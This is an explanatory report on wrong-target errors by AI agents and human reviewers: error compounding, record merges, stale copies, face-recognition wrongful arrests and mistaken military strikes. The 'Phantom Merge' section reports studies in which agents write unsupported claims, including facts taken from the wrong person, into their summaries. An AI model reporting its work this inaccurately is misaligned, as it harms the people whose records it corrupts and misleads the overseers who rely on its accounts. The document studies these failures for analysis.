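If the pin for the gas leak lands on the wrong house, the job goes into the utility's records under that address. The next agent to look up the house sees a reported leak but not the 60-metre radius. Everyone who works from the record then treats a guess as a fact. How far such an error spreads affects whether anyone can correct it later and whether a second check adds anything to the first.

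### Small errors over many steps

An agent at the utility might take ten steps to complete a cut-off, from finding the account to writing up the job. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$$

so nearly one job in ten contains a mistake. To get all ten right 99% of the time, the agent would need to get each one right about 99.9% of the time.

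This assumes that no step ever corrects an earlier one. Suppose instead that each step has a 20% chance of putting right a job that has already gone wrong. If $e_k$ is the chance that the job is wrong after $k$ steps, then

$$e_{k+1} = 0.8\,e_k + 0.01\,(1 - e_k)$$

and after ten steps it is 4.3% instead of 9.6%. So even a modest ability to recover more than halves the problem.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* found that agents rarely recovered from a single wrong argument in a tool call. An agent that has identified the wrong customer has few chances to recover, because every later step uses the same account number and finds a real customer. Making the later steps more reliable wouldn't help, since the agent can carry them all out perfectly on the wrong customer's account.

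### One false link

When software clusters matching records, a single false link can merge the records of two customers. If the software links an old mailing-list entry for "J. Alvarez" to both Jorge Alvarez and Julia Alvarez, she takes on his debt, and he gets any protection she had registered for her breathing machine.

The merge also destroys the evidence that would have prompted a check. Before the merge, a complete search for J. Alvarez on Elm Street returned two customers, so a careful agent asked which one the clerk meant. After it, the same search returns only one, so the agent proceeds without asking.

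Separating two people's merged records is easy if the company kept the original records and a log of the links. Otherwise, someone has to work out which records belong to whom. If Jorge had four records and Julia three, there are $2^6 - 1 = 63$ ways to divide the seven between two people. Notes that staff added after the merge may also describe both people.

An AI summary can merge two people's histories without changing the underlying records. In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation, near Halifax, Canada, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after its leaders read online that he had convictions related to sexual assault and internet luring. He had no such convictions. The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) reported that Google's AI-generated search summary had blended his biography with that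 of another man with the same last name. The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025) reported that, according to MacIsaac, the summary also listed him as being on the national sex offender registry.

Homan's *When AI gets it wrong* describes a complaint to Guernsey's data protection commissioner about the same kind of mistake. A search summary had attributed someone else's criminal history to the complainant, largely because the two shared a surname. Neither case involved an agent, but an agent that screens performers or tenants could read the same kind of summary and turn someone away before a person had seen the summary.

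### A real address that means "unknown"

MaxMind, a US company, sells a database that estimates the location of internet addresses, the numbers that identify devices on a network. When MaxMind could tell only that an address was somewhere in the United States, the database gave the coordinates 38.0000, −97.0000, which happen to fall in the front yard of a rented farmhouse in Kansas. The database placed more than 600 million internet addresses there, according to the NZ Herald.

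The journalist Kashmir Hill uncovered this in 2016. Pixel Envy's *An IP Mapping Glitch Turned a Kansas Farm Into a Digital Hell* quotes her findings that MaxMind had used the default for 14 years and that 5,000 companies relied on its data. Another extract from her report, in Fusion's *How an internet mapping glitch turned a random Kansas farm*, lists some of the people who came to the farm: FBI agents, tax collectors, police looking for runaway children and ambulance crews looking for suicidal veterans. Because the ambulance crews went to the wrong place, the default may also have harmed the veterans they were looking for.

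Four decimal places of latitude correspond to about 11 metres, so the coordinates looked precise enough to identify a house, even though the true location could have been anywhere in a country. If the database had left the field blank, a program expecting coordinates would probably have failed, and somebody would have had to deal with it. MaxMind warned against using its data to find individual homes, but police used it to track fraudsters, according to Business Insider's *This company made a decision in 2002 that's making life miserable*. MaxMind's co-founder said the company hadn't known about the problem until Hill got in touch.

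Hill found the default by searching the whole database, where implausibly many addresses were assigned to one spot. A visitor could not have discovered it from a single lookup. A utility could run the same test on its own records by counting how many unrelated customers share a birth date, phone number or meter location. If clerks enter 1 January 1900 whenever they don't know a birth date, two strangers' records can share that date, and matching software that doesn't recognise the default will add several points to their match score.

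### Copies that miss the correction

The US Social Security Administration sometimes records a living person as dead. Other agencies and banks use its death records, so the mistake can stop a person's benefits and freeze their bank account. Correcting the agency's entry doesn't automatically unfreeze the account, because the bank has already acted on its copy of the record.

Delays add up when a correction passes through several organizations. Suppose the utility corrects Julia's record, a debt collector refreshes its copy every 7 days, and a credit bureau takes the collector's data every 30 days. If the schedules are unrelated, the correction takes an average of 3.5 + 15 = 18.5 days to reach the bureau, and up to 37. If the collector imports only new debts, the correction never reaches the collector or the bureau.

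A copy can even undo the correction. Suppose the utility and the collector exchange records, and the newer version of a record replaces the older one. The utility clears Julia's debt on Monday. On Tuesday the collector adds a phone number to its old copy, which still shows the debt. That copy is now newer, so the debt reappears in the utility's billing system.

Wrong records in police databases also spread through later decisions, with worse consequences. According to the Italian justice minister's answer to a question in parliament (Ministero della giustizia, *Interrogazione a risposta scritta n. 4-03515 del dep. Dori*, 2025), police in Rome arrested a Romanian man on 24 September 2024 on a Swiss warrant in the Schengen database, which European countries share. The next day a court confirmed the arrest and ordered him held in prison, then ordered his release after learning at 5 p.m. that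 Switzerland had revoked the warrant.

It isn't certain that this was a stale record. OECD's *AI Error Leads to Wrongful Arrest of Innocent Man*, an AI-generated summary of press coverage, reports that the Swiss withdrew the warrant before the arrest and that an AI system misidentified the man. The minister's answer supports neither claim, because it gives the time of the Swiss message but not of the decision to withdraw the warrant, and it doesn't mention AI.

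Once the Swiss message arrived, release took only hours, because the authority that issued a warrant can cancel it. But someone who only shares a name with the wanted person has to show that he is somebody else while the warrant stays valid. Protothema's *His holiday in Italy turned sour* reported that in August 2025 Italian police arrested another Romanian at the start of a family holiday because he had the same name as a man wanted for theft. He spent nearly a month in prison, according to The Guardian Nigeria.

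### Two checks that read the same record

A second check adds little if it fails in the same cases as the first, as when two officers judge the same blurry photograph. If two checks each miss 10% of wrong targets, together they miss 1% if they fail independently, but close to 10% if both use the same bad record.

Most pairs of checks are somewhere in between. Let $g$ be the share of wrong targets that come from a bad record that every check reads, and let $r$ be each check's miss rate for the rest. If the checks fail independently on the rest, the share that gets past $n$ of them is

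$$g + (1-g)\,r^n$$

Suppose that 5% of wrong targets are missed by every check that reads the same file ($g$ = 5%). For one check to miss 10% overall, it must miss about 5.3% of the rest ($r$). Two such checks then miss 5.3% of all wrong targets and three miss 5.0%. Adding more checks of the same file, however accurate, cannot bring the figure below 5%. If the third check instead used a separate source and independently missed 10% of wrong targets, the three together would miss only about 0.5%.

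The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows how a target can pass several reviews this way. It happened on May 7, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency about 300 metres away. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, which had proposed the target, told Congress how the mistake survived (Tenet (1999), in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*):

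1. The CIA had the agency's street address, 2 Bulevar Umetnosti, but a strike needs coordinates. None of the three maps it used showed the agency. An officer estimated the position with a land-navigation technique that gives only a rough location, and settled on the embassy.
2. Three meetings at the CIA reviewed the target. Nobody asked how the officer had found it, and the file went to the military without any warning that the location was uncertain.
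3. Military reviewers compared the coordinates in the file with those that an analyst had put into a database. Tenet called this process circular.
4. Reviewers also searched for embassies, hospitals and other protected sites nearby. Every database that listed the Chinese embassy still had it at its old address, some four miles away, although it had moved in 1996.

The third step could confirm that nobody had mistyped the coordinates, but not that they were the right ones. The fourth was an independent check because it relied on a different fact. Tenet said the databases would have exposed the mistake if they had listed the embassy's correct address. Checking several databases added little because all of them had missed the embassy's move.

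American officials had visited the new embassy, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its correct address, but nobody had entered it in the databases. One intelligence officer who was not involved in choosing the target remembered that the procurement agency was a block away from the marked building, though even he did not suspect that the building was an embassy. He phoned a military officer in Naples three days before the strike and found evidence that evening that he was right, but left for training without passing it on. By the time he called again, the aircraft was on its way.

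This is the CIA's account of its own failure, though it reflects badly on the agency. Tenet also said the embassy's entry was so out of date because the databases existed to catalogue targets, and places that nobody meant to hit got little attention. A utility has the same bias, because it has much more reason to keep Jorge's debt up to date than to maintain the details that would protect Julia.

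### How an agent can confirm its own mistake

An agent can create this kind of circle without any help from a database, as in the earlier search for "Jorge Alvarez, 14 Elm Street". Beránek models this apparent verification as a loop. The agent has a state $s_t$, which includes its current beliefs. It takes an action $a_t$, gets an observation $o_{t+1}$, and updates its state:

$$s_{t+1} = \Phi(s_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

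The agent chooses its searches based on its current belief $s_t$, so a mistake in that belief affects what the searches return. The results can increasingly match the agent's expectations while the belief stays wrong. Beránek presents this as a possibility and gives no data on how often it happens.

Some invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose the agent starts out 20% sure that Jorge's account and the one at number 14 belong to the same person. A search that accepts near matches will return a supporting entry 90% of the time if the accounts do belong to one person, and 60% if they don't. One supporting entry should raise the agent's confidence to 27%. But if the agent assumes that the search returns a false supporting entry only 10% of the time, its confidence jumps to 69%, and three entries raise it to 99.5%. If all three came from copies of one mailing list, the right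 figure would still be 27%.

Beránek's rule against counting a shared source twice also covers results from the same query or hypothesis, but it works only if the system has recorded the connection. If two data brokers bought the same list and neither mentions it, their entries will look like separate evidence.

An agent can also keep two people's records apart and still mix them up when it writes its answer. Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *Phantom Merge*, studied answers in which an agent settles on one person or thing and makes claims about it that its own records don't support. They counted three kinds:

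- The claim is true of another candidate that the agent looked at, such as Jorge's debt appearing in a summary of Julia's account.
- The claim repeats something the user asked for as though the agent had found it. A user wants a waterproof jacket, and the agent describes its choice as waterproof without evidence.
- The claim contradicts what the agent saw in the chosen record, and neither of the other explanations applies.

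Only the first gives the target somebody else's facts, so the overall rates can mislead. Zhu and colleagues ran four open models on shopping and three kinds of customer service. The telecom support results, from 1,000 runs per model, show how much the mix varied.

| Model | Runs with at least one such claim (%) | Share of those claims taken from another candidate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 54.1 | 100 |
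| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.4 | 100 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 11.7 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.6 | 62.5 |

For airline support, 34.0% of Mixtral's runs had an unsupported claim, but none of the claims came from another candidate. These models are far behind the best ones of late 2026 and did the work badly, with Qwen completing only 4.1% of the telecom tasks correctly. About 17% of those correct runs, or roughly seven of 41, still contained a misattributed claim. An agent could cut off the right customer but put the wrong person's details in the account notes. That would turn the phantom merge into a real one, because the next agent would treat those details as fact.

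Zhu and colleagues also built a method to repair such answers. It uses the model's internal activity to estimate which claims are risky, then replaces them with facts from the chosen record or deletes them. On the shopping tasks, it cut the share of runs with a bad claim from 51.4% to 6.2%, and the repaired answers had about four fifths as many claims as before. These tasks came from a sample with unusually many such errors, so 51.4% is not a typical rate.

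The 6.2% may be too low, because the researchers scored the repaired answers with the same risk-estimation procedure that the repair relies on, and checked some by hand. A bad claim that the procedure can't detect would remain after the repair and be missing from the count. The repair also never changes the agent's choice of target. If the agent has picked Julia instead of Jorge, the repair will make its summary of Julia more accurate, but she will still be without power.

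### What correction achieves

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have an organisation correct inaccurate data about them. The organisation must also tell everyone it has disclosed the data to about the correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. For these rules to fix copies held elsewhere, the person first has to find out about the error, and the organisation has to know where the data went.

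MacIsaac found out because the First Nation confronted him. It later apologised and said he would be welcome to perform there in future. Google changed its results, though the false link remained in some searches. A search for his name alone no longer produced an AI biography, but adding a town connected with the other man produced, for a time, a summary that he had been "convicted of sexual assault".

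He also told The Globe and Mail that he worried about promoters who might have read the summary and quietly decided not to book him. Neither he nor Google knows who they are, so neither can send them a correction.

It is unclear whether Google apologised to Ashley MacIsaac. In December he said that it had, but in the lawsuit he filed in February 2026 he said that it hadn't, according to Particle.news' *Ashley MacIsaac Sues Google Over AI Summary*. He had asked for C$1.5 million. Powless (2026) reported in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* that he ended the case in July, so there was no ruling on whether Google was liable.

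The person who complained in Guernsey got the summary corrected after the regulator contacted the company and helped approach a second regulator that had jurisdiction. Homan writes that undoing the damage was not easy. Most people with a wrong entry in a company's files won't have help from two regulators.

James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, alleges in a lawsuit that Google's AI summaries in May 2025 said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). He says false summaries continued until at least late September 2026, long after he complained to Google. A judge has allowed part of the case to proceed, but Keene has not proved his claims. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that a Munich court found Google's summaries had falsely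 linked two publishers to scams, a ruling Google disputes.

These cases came to light because somebody complained, so they can't show how often correction works. But they suggest that correction fixes records much more reliably than it reverses what people did because of them. MacIsaac's concert on December 19 did not take place, and correcting Google's summary a week later could not change that.

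### When later repair would be enough

Let $d$ be the share of wrong-target actions that somebody discovers in time to help, and $h$ the average share of the harm that repair then undoes. If a wrong action does $L$ of harm on average, what remains is

$$L\,(1 - dh)$$

Suppose the utility discovers 80% of its wrongful cut-offs and repairs 70% of the harm in each of those. An average of $8,800 of the original $20,000 in harm remains. With a 2% chance of having the wrong customer, the $5 question about the house number would still prevent about $158 of harm per cut-off. The utility could rely on repair alone only if it undid about 98.6% of the harm, even before counting the cost of repair. An apology is probably enough for a misdirected reminder letter.

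Nobody seems to have measured $d$ or $h$ for agents. To estimate $h$, a company could trace a set of confirmed mistakes through every system that received the data and record how long each copy stayed wrong, whether the error came back after the correction, and what the victim lost in the meantime. It could also put a harmless false detail into test accounts, correct it a week later, and see which copies still contained it after a month.

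Estimating $d$ would take a random audit like the one described for match scores, because complaints reveal only the mistakes people noticed. For cut-offs, someone would also have to visit each meter to check whether the right household was cut off.

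## Whether human checkers catch a wrong target

A clerk who has to approve each service cut-off may notice that an agent has picked the wrong person named Alvarez. Confirmation boxes in hospitals and name checks at banks prevent some similar mistakes. But police officers, prosecutors, judges and military commanders have also approved action against the wrong person or building, sometimes after several of them had reviewed the file. The public knows about these cases because the review failed, so they aren't evidence of how often reviews fail, but they show what the reviewers looked at and which available fact would have stopped them.

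### What a face search gives the reviewer

Police who have a photograph of an unknown suspect can use software to compare it with a gallery of known people, such as a collection of mugshots. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests this software. One of its scientists, Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, distinguishes two ways to run the search:

- With a threshold, the system returns a face only if its similarity score is high enough, so it may return nobody.
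- Without one, the system returns the closest faces, perhaps eight of them, for a person to review. It does this even if the suspect isn't in the gallery.

NIST's best-known accuracy figures are for searches that use a threshold. NIST sets the threshold so that three in 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the gallery still return somebody, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST*. In early 2023 the best program missed the right person in 0.12% of searches of 12 million mugshots, according to results in Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which made that program, reports that it came first again in the 12-million search in August 2026, and that it made over 40% fewer errors on border photographs than with its 2025 version.

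Suppose police run 1,000 searches, and the suspect is in the gallery for 500 of them. At the 2023 rates, searches with a threshold would find about 499 of those suspects and name an innocent person once or twice. Without a threshold, the other 500 searches would each return a list of only innocent people. If reviewers wrongly picked somebody from one in ten of those lists, 50 innocent people would become suspects. The low error rate that NIST measures doesn't apply to these searches, because a reviewer, rather than a threshold, decides whether anyone on the list is a match.

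The reviewer also gets the hardest images. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, true matches scored too low to tell apart from false ones, so a person had to decide. Grother warns that very low-resolution images can produce high scores between strangers. A still from a security camera may be small, dark or blurred.

False matches are also more common for some groups than others. Grother reports results for one program that compares two faces at a time. Among men aged 20 to 35, at a fixed threshold, it wrongly matched about one pair in 24,000 when both men were born in Poland and about one in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana.

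### Six months in jail for a resemblance

In December 2019 somebody impersonated a customer at a SunTrust bank branch in Maryland and withdrew money. Police later charged Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group whose lawyers represent her, and Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, describe how her name got from a search result to a warrant:

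1. A bank investigator sent a picture from the security cameras to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators.
2. Somebody on the list ran a face search and sent back Williams's name and photo. The bank's memo doesn't record who did this, or how many other candidates the search returned.
3. The investigator passed her name to the police and mentioned the face search. One detective wrote that he didn't know how the bank had identified her and would need "a separate verification". Nobody seems to have done one.
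4. A second detective compared the surveillance pictures with Williams's old arrest photos and decided that they showed the same woman.
5. He applied for a warrant. His application stated that the bank's investigator had "developed" her as a suspect, and left out the face search.

The file contained enough to raise doubts. Williams's criminal record listed a job in Oklahoma and earlier addresses in Ohio and Colorado, but no contact with Maryland. Her Facebook posts placed her in Oklahoma at the time of the withdrawals, and phone or bank records could have confirmed that she was there.

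Military police found the warrant in June 2021, when Williams was on a food delivery to an army base with her daughter. She spent six months in jail in two states and lost her job. Part of that time was for charges in two more Maryland counties that relied on the same identification. The investigator had told detectives there only that somebody had "recognized" Williams as a suspect in the first case, so they knew even less about where her name came from. Prosecutors dropped all the charges. This is her lawyers' account, and a court may never examine it because, as they accept, the deadline for suing over malicious prosecution has passed.

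The second detective's comparison added almost no independent evidence. Suppose he would mistake one stranger in 1,000 for the woman in the surveillance pictures. A gallery of 12 million people would contain 12,000 such strangers, and a face search puts them near the top of the list. When he agreed that Williams looked like the suspect, he confirmed only that the software had found a similar face, which it does whether or not it has found the right person.

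### A photo from a fake ID

Angela Lipps of Tennessee was jailed in July 2025 over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had run the photo on a suspect's fake ID through their face-recognition software, which returned a picture of Lipps from social media, and had passed the result on to Fargo police. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, said his detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched the surveillance pictures, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026).

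The software might not have made a mistake. If the criminal had put a picture of Lipps on the ID, the search correctly found the woman in the picture, but the detectives needed to know who was carrying the card. The utility would make the same kind of error if its agent correctly identified the person named on an account and assumed that person lived at the house.

Four sets of officials could have caught the error, but only West Fargo's detectives held back. They had a similar case and decided that they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone, while Fargo's detective went ahead. In March 2026 Zibolski defended the process by saying that a prosecutor had reviewed the investigation and a judge had then issued the warrant (Coen, 2026, *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*). But the prosecutor and judge relied on what the Fargo police had put in the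 file, so they could not easily have discovered that nobody had searched the surveillance pictures.

Lipps's bank records showed that she was in Tennessee when the crimes took place. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that her lawsuit also describes differences in build, facial features and tattoos between her and the woman in the footage. According to the police timeline, a Fargo detective first interviewed her on December 19, more than five months after her arrest. The jail released her within a week of the interview.

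Lipps spent 163 days in custody, but the false match may not account for all of that time, because authorities in Tennessee used part of it to deal with alleged probation violations. She says she lost her home and car. Fargo's lawyers deny all her allegations and have asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). The city's interim police chief conceded to A&E Crime + Investigation that the first investigation "could have been more complete".

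### Rules that a match is only a lead

In April 2026 Yu and Wessler counted 14 people whom US police had wrongfully arrested after relying on a false face match. At least two more cases are known. Police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024. A man from North Carolina spent three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition*.

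In several of the 14 cases, the evidence against the match was visible. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man New York police were looking for. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, unlike the suspect in the picture. Michael Oliver had tattoos down both arms. Police didn't wait for fingerprint and DNA results that would have pointed to someone other than Nijeer Parks.

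At least seven of the arrests followed a photo lineup, including Robert Williams's in Detroit in January 2020. Detectives investigating a theft of watches showed his photo and five others to a security contractor, who had seen the thief only on video. She picked Williams, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. A witness who guesses at random has a one-in-six chance of picking any given person from such a lineup. But if software chose one face because it resembles the thief and an officer chose the other five as fillers, the witness is much more likely to pick the face the software chose.

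Most police policies already treat a match as a lead that needs further evidence, and the ACLU says that police had been warned of this in most of the known cases. In Kentucky, Osorio alleges in his complaint that his arrest violated such a policy. A federal judge let his lawsuit proceed in November 2026, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

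These policies often don't specify what counts as further evidence. The police in Montgomery County, who were the first to charge Kimberlee Williams, had no policy on face recognition at the time. They now require "additional, independently obtained evidence", but a detective could think that comparing two photographs meets this requirement. Detroit closed this gap in a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams. Its officers can't seek an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a lineup, and a supervisor must confirm that other reliable evidence exists before anyone holds the lineup. Indiana has a similar law.

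Detroit accounts for three of the 14 arrests, the last in February 2023. The absence of later arrests is encouraging, but three in four years is too few to show that the rule caused it.

### The wrong house in Atlanta

Human checkers can miss a wrong address, even though a place is usually easier to check than a face because most houses have a number. In October 2017 an FBI team broke down the door of Curtrina Martin's home in Atlanta before dawn, set off a stun grenade and pointed guns at her and her partner while her seven-year-old son was in his bedroom. The warrant was for a suspected gang member's house on another street. The agent in charge said his own GPS device had directed him to Martin's address, but nobody could confirm this because he had thrown the device away.

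According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Martin v. United States* (2025), the street sign and the number on the mailbox would both have shown the agents that they were at the wrong house, but they found out only once they were inside. At the hearing, the government's lawyer argued that stopping to check the number could have exposed the agents to gunfire. The argument that a check can create more danger than it prevents is weak here, because somebody could have driven past and read the mailbox before the team got out of its vehicles.

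In June 2025 the court unanimously revived the family's lawsuit, which lower courts had rejected. It told the appeals court to consider, among other things, whether an exemption for officials' discretionary decisions protects the government. If that exemption covers an official's choice of how to find a house, the family could again be left without compensation. AI had no known part in the raid, but an AI agent that plans a visit from a single map result would repeat the mistake.

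### Air strikes in Kunduz, Kabul and Minab

In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 people. The crew meant to hit a government building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had captured. US Central Command published its investigation in April 2016, and it describes a long series of missed chances:

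1. The crew took off early without a full briefing or the list of protected sites, and an equipment failure prevented them from receiving updates in the air.
2. After they moved away from what they thought was a missile, their targeting system became less accurate. The correct coordinates now pointed to an open field.
3. They looked nearby for a large building that fitted the description from troops on the ground, and settled on the hospital.
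4. When the aircraft returned to its original position, the same coordinates pointed to the correct building. The crew trusted the description instead.
5. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. The staff there had the list of protected sites, which included the hospital, but didn't notice that the coordinates matched.

In Kunduz, the machine eventually produced the right result, but people overruled it. The failure at headquarters also differed from the one in Belgrade, where the databases had the wrong address for the Chinese embassy, because the Kunduz list was correct but nobody compared it with the target in time. A computer could have done that in a fraction of a second by calculating the distance from the proposed target to every site on the list and stopping the process if any was too close.

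On August 29, 2021, American drone operators followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours without discovering that they had the wrong target. They believed the driver was planning a suicide bombing, but he was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group. Commanders interpreted his stops and the containers he loaded as preparations for an attack. The New York Times later reported that the containers held water. The strike killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, including seven children.

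An Air Force inspector general reviewed the strike and attributed it to execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication, but found no violation of law. He said the video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, but that the child was easy to miss. It has not been established that AI played a role in the decision.

Eight hours of watching might not have helped. If an aid worker and a bomber were equally likely to make each stop, the stops gave no evidence of which one the driver was, but an observer who already suspected him could count every stop against him. An agent can become surer of a mistaken merge with every search for the same reason. The inspector general recommended having a separate team challenge the main team's interpretation, which would help most if the separate team's members hadn't spent the day watching the car.

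On February 28, 2026, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. In March the New York Times reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible. According to the newspaper, officers had prepared the target using outdated intelligence that still listed the school building as part of the military base next door.

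The role of AI in the Minab strike is much less certain. US forces used AI tools to process intelligence during the campaign, and some members of Congress asked whether such tools had helped select the school. Their use in the campaign doesn't establish that they did, and officials told the Times that human error was the more likely cause. The outdated record would be a danger either way, since an AI system and a human planner would both read that the building belonged to the base. A recent satellite picture showing a playground would have been a better check than rereading the file.

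### Experiments on people who review matches

These cases can't show how much the computer's suggestion influenced the reviewers, because nobody knows what they would have decided without it. Experiments can.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on a task from passport offices. Each participant saw a photo of an applicant and a list of similar faces that software had picked from a large database, and had to decide whether the applicant was on the list. Participants got more than half of the adult faces wrong. Passport officers who did this work every day were no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better than both groups.

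The software has improved a great deal since 2015, which may make some of these decisions harder. A better program is more likely to find the right person if he is in the database, but it will also find closer lookalikes if he isn't.

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how likely it was that two photos showed the same person. Some volunteers first saw a label giving a decision supposedly made by a computer or another person. The label shifted their ratings by a full step on the scale, and it made no difference whether the decision was attributed to a computer or a person.

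The volunteers were just as good at distinguishing matching pairs from non-matching ones when they saw a label. What changed was how much resemblance they required before they accepted a match. Suppose that the resemblance they perceive follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, with an average of 0 for non-matching pairs and 1.5 for matching ones. A reviewer who accepts every pair above a cut-off $c$ will wrongly accept a share

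$$1 - \Phi(c)$$

of the non-matching pairs, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and correctly accept

$$1 - \Phi(c - 1.5)$$

of the matching ones. With $c = 0.75$, these are 23% and 77%. If a label saying "match" lowers $c$ to 0.45, they rise to 33% and 85%. The reviewer is looking just as carefully but approves nearly half as many false matches again. Every candidate from a face search arrives with a label of this kind, since the software has already picked it out.

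The order of the candidates also affects which mistakes checkers make. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, inserted 3,680 computer-generated lists into the normal work of 23 fingerprint examiners, who made 55,200 comparisons. The researchers varied where the correct print appeared. False identifications were more likely near the top of the list, even when the correct print was further down. Because the examiners were experts doing their usual casework, this is stronger evidence than a test on volunteers. A clerk who sees Julia listed above Jorge could make the same mistake.

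People can still help a lot if they judge the evidence for themselves first. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) had people and software separately rate the same difficult pairs of faces, then averaged their ratings. One examiner combined with the best program was more accurate than two examiners combined. This supports asking the clerk for the house number before showing the agent's choice.

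### Whether the reviewers failed or skipped the check

Defenders of human review can reply that most of these people didn't do the review. Police policy required detectives to find independent evidence, and they didn't look for it. The FBI agents didn't read the mailbox. West Fargo's detectives had the same match as Fargo's and charged nobody. Defenders would therefore enforce the checks and train the people who do them. Breeden (2026) offers some support for training, reporting in *The ears have it in NIST’s facial recognition research* that trained forensic examiners can often identify someone from one or two facial features, and tend to start far from the eyes.

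The reply is right about what went wrong, but it doesn't follow that more human review would have prevented it. If busy people often skip a check, any estimate of its benefit has to count the times they skip it. Some of the reviewers also did what their procedure required. The judge in the Lipps case reviewed the application and issued a warrant, and no rule required the judge to ask which photo West Fargo had searched. A check would be harder to skip if the software couldn't produce a warrant application until someone attached evidence of where the suspect was, though an officer could still attach something useless.

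Defenders also point out that nobody hears about the errors that reviewers catch. If the software produces $W$ wrong matches that would lead to an arrest unless somebody stopped them, and reviewers catch a share $s$, the number of wrongful arrests is

$$W(1 - s)$$

Sixteen arrests could mean that reviewers caught only four out of 20 wrong matches, or 15,984 out of 16,000. There are probably also wrongful arrests that nobody has traced to a face search, especially when the warrant application doesn't mention one, as in Kimberlee Williams's case.

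CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026), a post by a company that sells face-recognition software, reports that cameras in a Western Australian trial scanned 1.38 million faces and produced nine wrong alerts, with a person reviewing each alert. Nine wrong alerts are too few to estimate reliably how often reviewers approve one. Even if they had rejected all nine, their true rate of approving wrong alerts could be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence.

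A reviewer who catches the error also has to be able to stop the action. In October 2025, an AI camera system at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. According to The Conversation's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions*, police drew their weapons and handcuffed the student, 17-year-old Taki Allen. The principal later told parents that the district's security staff had reviewed and cancelled the alert. The principal had contacted the school's police officer anyway. The system misidentified an object rather than a person, but the same problem would arise if a clerk rejected a cut-off order that the agent had already sent to another system.

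### What data would decide

The simplest way to measure how often reviewers approve a wrong match is to plant errors in their normal work, as Dror and colleagues did with fingerprints. A police force could insert searches in which it knows that every candidate is innocent, and stop any match a reviewer approves before it reaches a prosecutor. If reviewers rejected all the candidates in 300 such searches, the force could be 95% confident that they approve a match in fewer than one in 100. The reviewers shouldn't know which searches are tests, and the tests should include close lookalikes and poor pictures, or the result will understate their error rate.

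Planted errors would also help separate the two explanations. The force would record whether each reviewer checked where the candidate was at the time of the crime. If nearly all the wrong approvals came from reviewers who skipped that check, the defenders would be right that enforcing it is enough. If reviewers did the check and still approved many innocent people, the procedure itself would need to change. Careful people may be more likely to do the check, so the best test would have the computer require location evidence from a randomly chosen half of the reviewers.

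To count real errors, police would have to record every search, including the picture used, all the candidates, the reviewer's decision and the outcome of the case. Very little of this is public. The Conversation's article notes that no public registry covers the AI tools that American police use, and that some forces have no policy on when to rely on them. In Kimberlee Williams's case, even the detectives who sought her arrest apparently didn't know who had run the search.

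The utility could run the same test much more easily by adding a few false cut-off requests to each clerk's queue. Each would name a paid-up neighbour instead of the customer who owes money, and the billing system would block the cut-off if the clerk approved it. The utility should spread these requests over the whole working day, because a clerk who catches every error in the first 20 requests may miss errors by the 200th.

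## Whether more capable agents notice a wrong target

An AI agent can read the last cut-off request of the day as closely as the first, whereas a clerk may stop reading properly by the 200th. Some people therefore expect wrong-target actions to become rarer as models improve, even if the tools around them stay the same. A better model is more likely to notice that Julia Alvarez's zero balance is odd, and the newest models that Zhao and colleagues tested always opened a second record when the search reported one.

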